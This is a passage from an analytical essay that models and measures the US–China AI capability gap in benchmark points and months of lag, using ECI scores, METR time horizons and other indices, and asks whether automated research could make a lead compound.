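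In the same model, if the follower stole the leader's best AI model at the starting point, the gap would drop to zero, but with the same rates as before, half of the old gap would be back after 14 months. To gain more than that, the follower would have to steal repeatedly, or steal an AI model that permanently speeds up the follower's research, such as the automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's worst case.

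### What each argument needs from λ

For the erosion argument to hold, λ has to be large and stay large once research is automated. Dividing the gap by g gives the lag in years:

lag = (1 − f/g)/λ

If the follower's own work is two-thirds as fast as the leader's, as it was at the starting point, a three-month lag requires a λ of 1.3 and a one-month lag requires a λ of 4. The lag approaches zero only if λ becomes very large or the follower's own rate catches up with the leader's.

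Even a moderate λ limits how many months behind the follower can fall. With λ fixed at 0.6, the lag cannot settle above 1/0.6 years, or 20 months, however fast the leader moves, though the gap in points has no such limit.

If λ is zero, the gap keeps growing indefinitely. At the starting rates, it grows by 5 points a year and the lag grows by four months a year. Much tighter security at American companies, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would push λ towards zero. Chip controls mainly lower f, because they slow the follower's own research.

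A lead that grows merely because the leader works faster does not yet compound in the strict sense, where being ahead itself speeds up the leader. That requires another term. Let the leader gain an extra κ points a year for every point of its lead:

dG/dt = g − f − (λ − κ)G

If κ is 0.3 and λ is 0.6, the gap still settles, but at 16.7 points instead of 8.3. If κ is at least as large as λ, the gap grows without limit. A lead can therefore compound even when λ is above zero, as long as the follower gains less from each point of the gap than the leader does. Diminishing returns would eventually reduce κ, and the gap would settle again.

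A measured gap is not enough to estimate λ. The starting gap of 8.3 points would also result from a follower with f = 5 and λ = 1.2, which depends heavily on the leader, or from one with f = 14 and λ = 0.12, which does nearly everything itself. If the leader's rate doubled, the dependent follower's lag would settle at about eight months, while the independent follower's would keep growing for many years, towards four and a half years. Estimating λ therefore requires observing how a follower responds to a change, such as in the pace of the frontier or in the follower's access to the leader's models.

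### When a steady lag hides a growing gap

When the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in points. At the 6 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. At the 14 points a year since September 2024, the same lag equals 8.2 points.

The lag can even shorten while the gap widens. In the second case in the table, where only the leader's rate doubles, the gap takes several years to approach its new level. The lag moves the wrong way first:

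| Time since the leader's rate doubled | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 months | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 year | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| 2 years | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| Eventually | 33.3 | 13.3 |

During the first six months, the follower passes levels that the leader reached at its old pace of 15 points a year. The follower is now gaining more than 15 points a year because the wider gap gives it more to copy. Each month it therefore covers more than a month of the leader's past progress, and the lag shrinks. Once the follower reaches levels that the leader attained at the new pace, the lag starts to grow.

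Someone who measured the gap only in months would conclude after half a year that the follower was catching up, even though the gap in points had grown by more than three-quarters. On the ECI, China's lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1, four months after the frontier sped up in September 2024. This resembles the early dip in the model, but it may be a coincidence because R1 was a single release.

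## Whether the lead grew or shrank

The American lead in ECI points narrowed until early 2025, widened until the spring of 2026 and then narrowed again. The Chinese lag in months was much shorter in 2026 than in early 2024, although the gap in points was about the same. The lead did not grow or shrink steadily in either unit.

### Points and months on four dates

All scores in the table below come from the edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Each gap is the best American score minus the best Chinese score on that date, and is not Epoch AI's own figure. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals. The lag runs from the release of the first American model that scored more than one point above the best Chinese model.

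| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o, 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | DeepSeek-V2, 124.6 (119.0–127.1) | 4.2 | 14.0 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 31 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Kimi K3, 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 5.2 | 4.4 |

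Between May 2024 and January 2025, the gap in points barely changed, but the lag fell from 14 months to one. If counted from o1-mini, the most recent American model that R1 matched, the lag fell to four months. The gap in points almost tripled during 2025.

An edition of the index that ends in December 2025 gives nearly the same results. In Epoch AI's scores from that edition, the gaps on the first three dates are 2.8, 3.0 and 8.7 points. The 8.7-point gap is between Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, and Qwen3-Max, at 145.3.

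If the errors in the two countries' scores are independent, the gap in May 2024 could have been anywhere from zero to ten points. The later figures are more certain. On the same assumption, the gap grew by two to nine points during 2025, so the increase is unlikely to be measurement error.

### Averages instead of single dates

The choice of dates matters more than the errors, because three of the four dates fall on or just after the release of a record-setting Chinese model. On 6 May 2024, the day before DeepSeek released V2, the gap was 10.6 points. On 19 January 2025, the day before its release of R1, the gap was 9.6 points. Someone comparing those two days with the end of December 2025 would conclude that the lead had shrunk slightly.

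Daily averages avoid this problem. These use the same scores and the same rule for the lag:

| Period | Average gap in points | Average lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| July to December 2024 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| July and August 2026 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The gap in points fell by a third between early 2024 and early 2025, then rose above its starting level. The first row may overstate the gap, because some Chinese models from that winter, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, have no ECI score.

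Most of the early fall in the lag happened on a single day. On 6 June 2024 the best Chinese model was still more than one point below GPT-4, which was almost 15 months old. The next day Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which came within a point of GPT-4. The first American model more than a point ahead was now Claude 3 Opus, so the lag dropped to just over three months. The gap in points shrank by only 0.75, but the lag fell by about a year because the best American scores had hardly risen in the year after GPT-4.

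### The acceleration of 2024

After that flat year, the frontier sped up. To date the change, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and picked out the 17 models that had set a record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

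The speed-up is better established than its date or size. When Epoch AI resampled the data, a two-line model scored better than a single line 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. The second slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first, and the breakpoint could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, which might fit the data equally well. In a later analysis, it dated the change to the first reasoning models in September 2024.

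China's lag nearly halved between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, even though the difference in capability grew slightly, because the pace of improvement was faster. At 8.3 points a year, an eight-point gap equals 11.5 months, and at 15.5 points a year it equals just over six. Those figures are close to the actual lags in the two periods.

Chinese developers may have kept pace by gaining more ground for each point by which they trailed. The record resembles the case in the leader-follower model in which both countries' own rates of progress and the rate of catching up all double, so the gap stays constant and the lag halves. This evidence is weak, because the gap in early 2024 may not have settled and two periods are too few to determine three unknown rates.

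### A check with task lengths

The research organisation METR measures AI progress in a different unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. Epoch AI lists METR's results for models from both countries, which allow the same comparison:

| Date | Best American horizon | Best Chinese horizon | Ratio | Lag in months |
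|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | 8.6 minutes (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2.2 minutes (Qwen2-72B) | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 20 January 2025 | 39 minutes (o1) | 27 minutes (DeepSeek-R1) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | 137 minutes (GPT-5) | 54 minutes (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 2.5 | 8.4 |

The lag was again smallest with R1 and grew during 2025. By the end of November, Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the longest American time horizon to 289 minutes, more than five times Kimi K2 Thinking's.

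Time horizons grow by doubling, so if a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the ratio of the leader's horizon to its own stays constant while the difference in minutes grows. That ratio rose during 2025, so faster growth at the frontier can't be the whole explanation. However, the margins of error are wide. METR's interval is 25 to 98 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking and 67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5. The list also has only seven Chinese models, so a stronger one may be missing.

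### What the other measures show

Other measurements made in 2026 point in every direction:

| Measure | Period | Unit | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's fitted lines, five domains | To April 2026 | Points of fitted ability | Widening |
| Artificial Analysis index | To May 2026 | Index points | Steady |
| scaling01's lines, Artificial Analysis index | To July 2026 | Index points | Narrowing, with a crossing in late 2027 |
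| scaling01's lines, ECI | To July 2026 | ECI points | About six months, with no crossing |
| AISI, open models on cyber tasks | Early 2025 to 2026 | Months | Shrank from 6–10 to 4–7 |
| Arena, text votes | February 2025 to March 2026 | Rating points | Grew from 5 to 39 |
| LiveBench | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | Per cent | Shrank from 10–15 to 3 |

The first two rows come from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, which in May 2026 compared CAISI's chart with one from Artificial Analysis. The article raised the suspicion that CAISI has a political agenda and treated Artificial Analysis's steadier chart as the independent one. CAISI is more cautious in its text than in its chart, writing only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. When two straight trend lines diverge, the lag in months grows along with the gap in points, so eight months can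 describe only the recent end of such a chart.

#### Differences in dates

Much of the disagreement disappears when each figure is compared with the ECI gap at the time. Arena's gap was 5 points in February 2025, just after R1, when the ECI gap was 3 points. By March 2026, Arena's gap had risen to 39 points and the ECI gap was about 10. CAISI released its evaluation on 1 May 2026, when the ECI gap was 10.7 points, the widest since December 2024. LiveBench's 3% figure came immediately after a strong Chinese release. A measure that starts in early 2025 and ends in the spring of 2026 will probably show the lead growing, while one that continues into the summer may show it shrinking.

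#### Differences in tests

The measured gap can depend heavily on the test, even for the same model in the same month. Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people vote on web pages that models have built, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means Kimi K3 would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

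Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the model between these extremes, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) emphasised the coding votes. On the day of the announcement, the ECI gap fell from 8.9 points to 5.2, which left more than half of the lead in place.

#### Differences in units

AISI's result is the only one in the table stated purely in months. The midpoint of its range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If American models' cyber ability was growing at least 45% faster at the end of the period than at the start, the gap in ability did not shrink. That is plausible, because CAISI found that even a four-month lag in cyber tasks had come to mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder describes CAISI's cyber chart as showing both countries' lines rising since early 2025, with the Chinese line always below the American one.

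### Whether the record tests compounding

People still did nearly all AI research between 2023 and 2025, so the record from those years cannot test the argument that automated research would make a lead compound. It can test only the weaker claim that a country with more chips and money will pull steadily ahead even without automated research, and the United States did not pull steadily ahead.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

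The two findings are compatible. If Claude completed its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), well short of double. In practice, Claude's share also takes time, and experiments still have to wait for computing power. The 26% may also include work that nobody would have done without AI, in which case it would overstate Claude's contribution to the company's progress.

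The timing of changes in the ECI gap offers little evidence of compounding so far. Most of the widening happened between 18 November and 11 December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro raised the American record by almost five points. Two months later, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. In the first half of 2026, as that share grew, American models gained 7.4 points and Chinese models 7.1, so the gap hardly changed. Kimi K3 then narrowed it by 3.8 points.

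From GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose about 15 points a year on the ECI, close to the trend since September 2024. Anthropic improved faster, at 25 points a year by scaling01's estimate, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for OpenAI. Being ahead cannot explain Anthropic's faster pace, because it never led on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026 and spent most of that time catching up with OpenAI and Google.

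This is weak evidence against compounding, because automated research in the summer of 2026 would improve models that come out months later, and a company could use its best systems internally long before it sold them. Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, have reported that their own models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder. Scaling01 rates Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI experiments run efficiently on chips. If Chinese models are nearly as useful for research as American ones, automation speeds up the follower too, and the leader gains less from being ahead.

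### What else moved the gap

Even for the years when people did the research, the record can't separate the effect of being ahead from several other causes.

American limits on chip sales slowed Chinese developers by an unknown amount throughout the period. A gap that stayed roughly level under those limits might have closed without them. In 2026 the US government also restricted American models. Fortune (2026) reported that it had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, after researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards, and had told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. These restrictions would tend to shrink the measured gap in the same months that Kimi K3 appeared.

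Leading Chinese developers hardly increased their training compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, took about 5% more than R1 had in January. The exception is Qwen3-Max, whose estimate is speculative but more than three times as high. The lack of growth in compute may be why Chinese scores stalled that autumn, and Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap again, was by far the largest open-weight model yet. But compute alone doesn't predict scores well. OpenAI used about 110 times as much for GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek did for V3, and GPT-4.5 scored less than one point above V3's March 2025 update.

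The open release of R1 probably helped other Chinese developers more than the leading American companies, which already had reasoning models. One company could therefore help its whole country catch up faster by publishing its models, or slow that progress by stopping.

The gap depends on one model per country at any time, and single releases have changed it substantially. DeepSeek-V2 cut it by 7.5 points, R1 by 6.6 and Kimi K3 by 3.8. If DeepSeek had never released R1 or its May update, and everything else had stayed the same, the average gap in the first half of 2025 would have been 8.5 points instead of 5.3. The US lead would then have looked larger in early 2025 than a year before, and there would be little evidence that China was catching up that winter.
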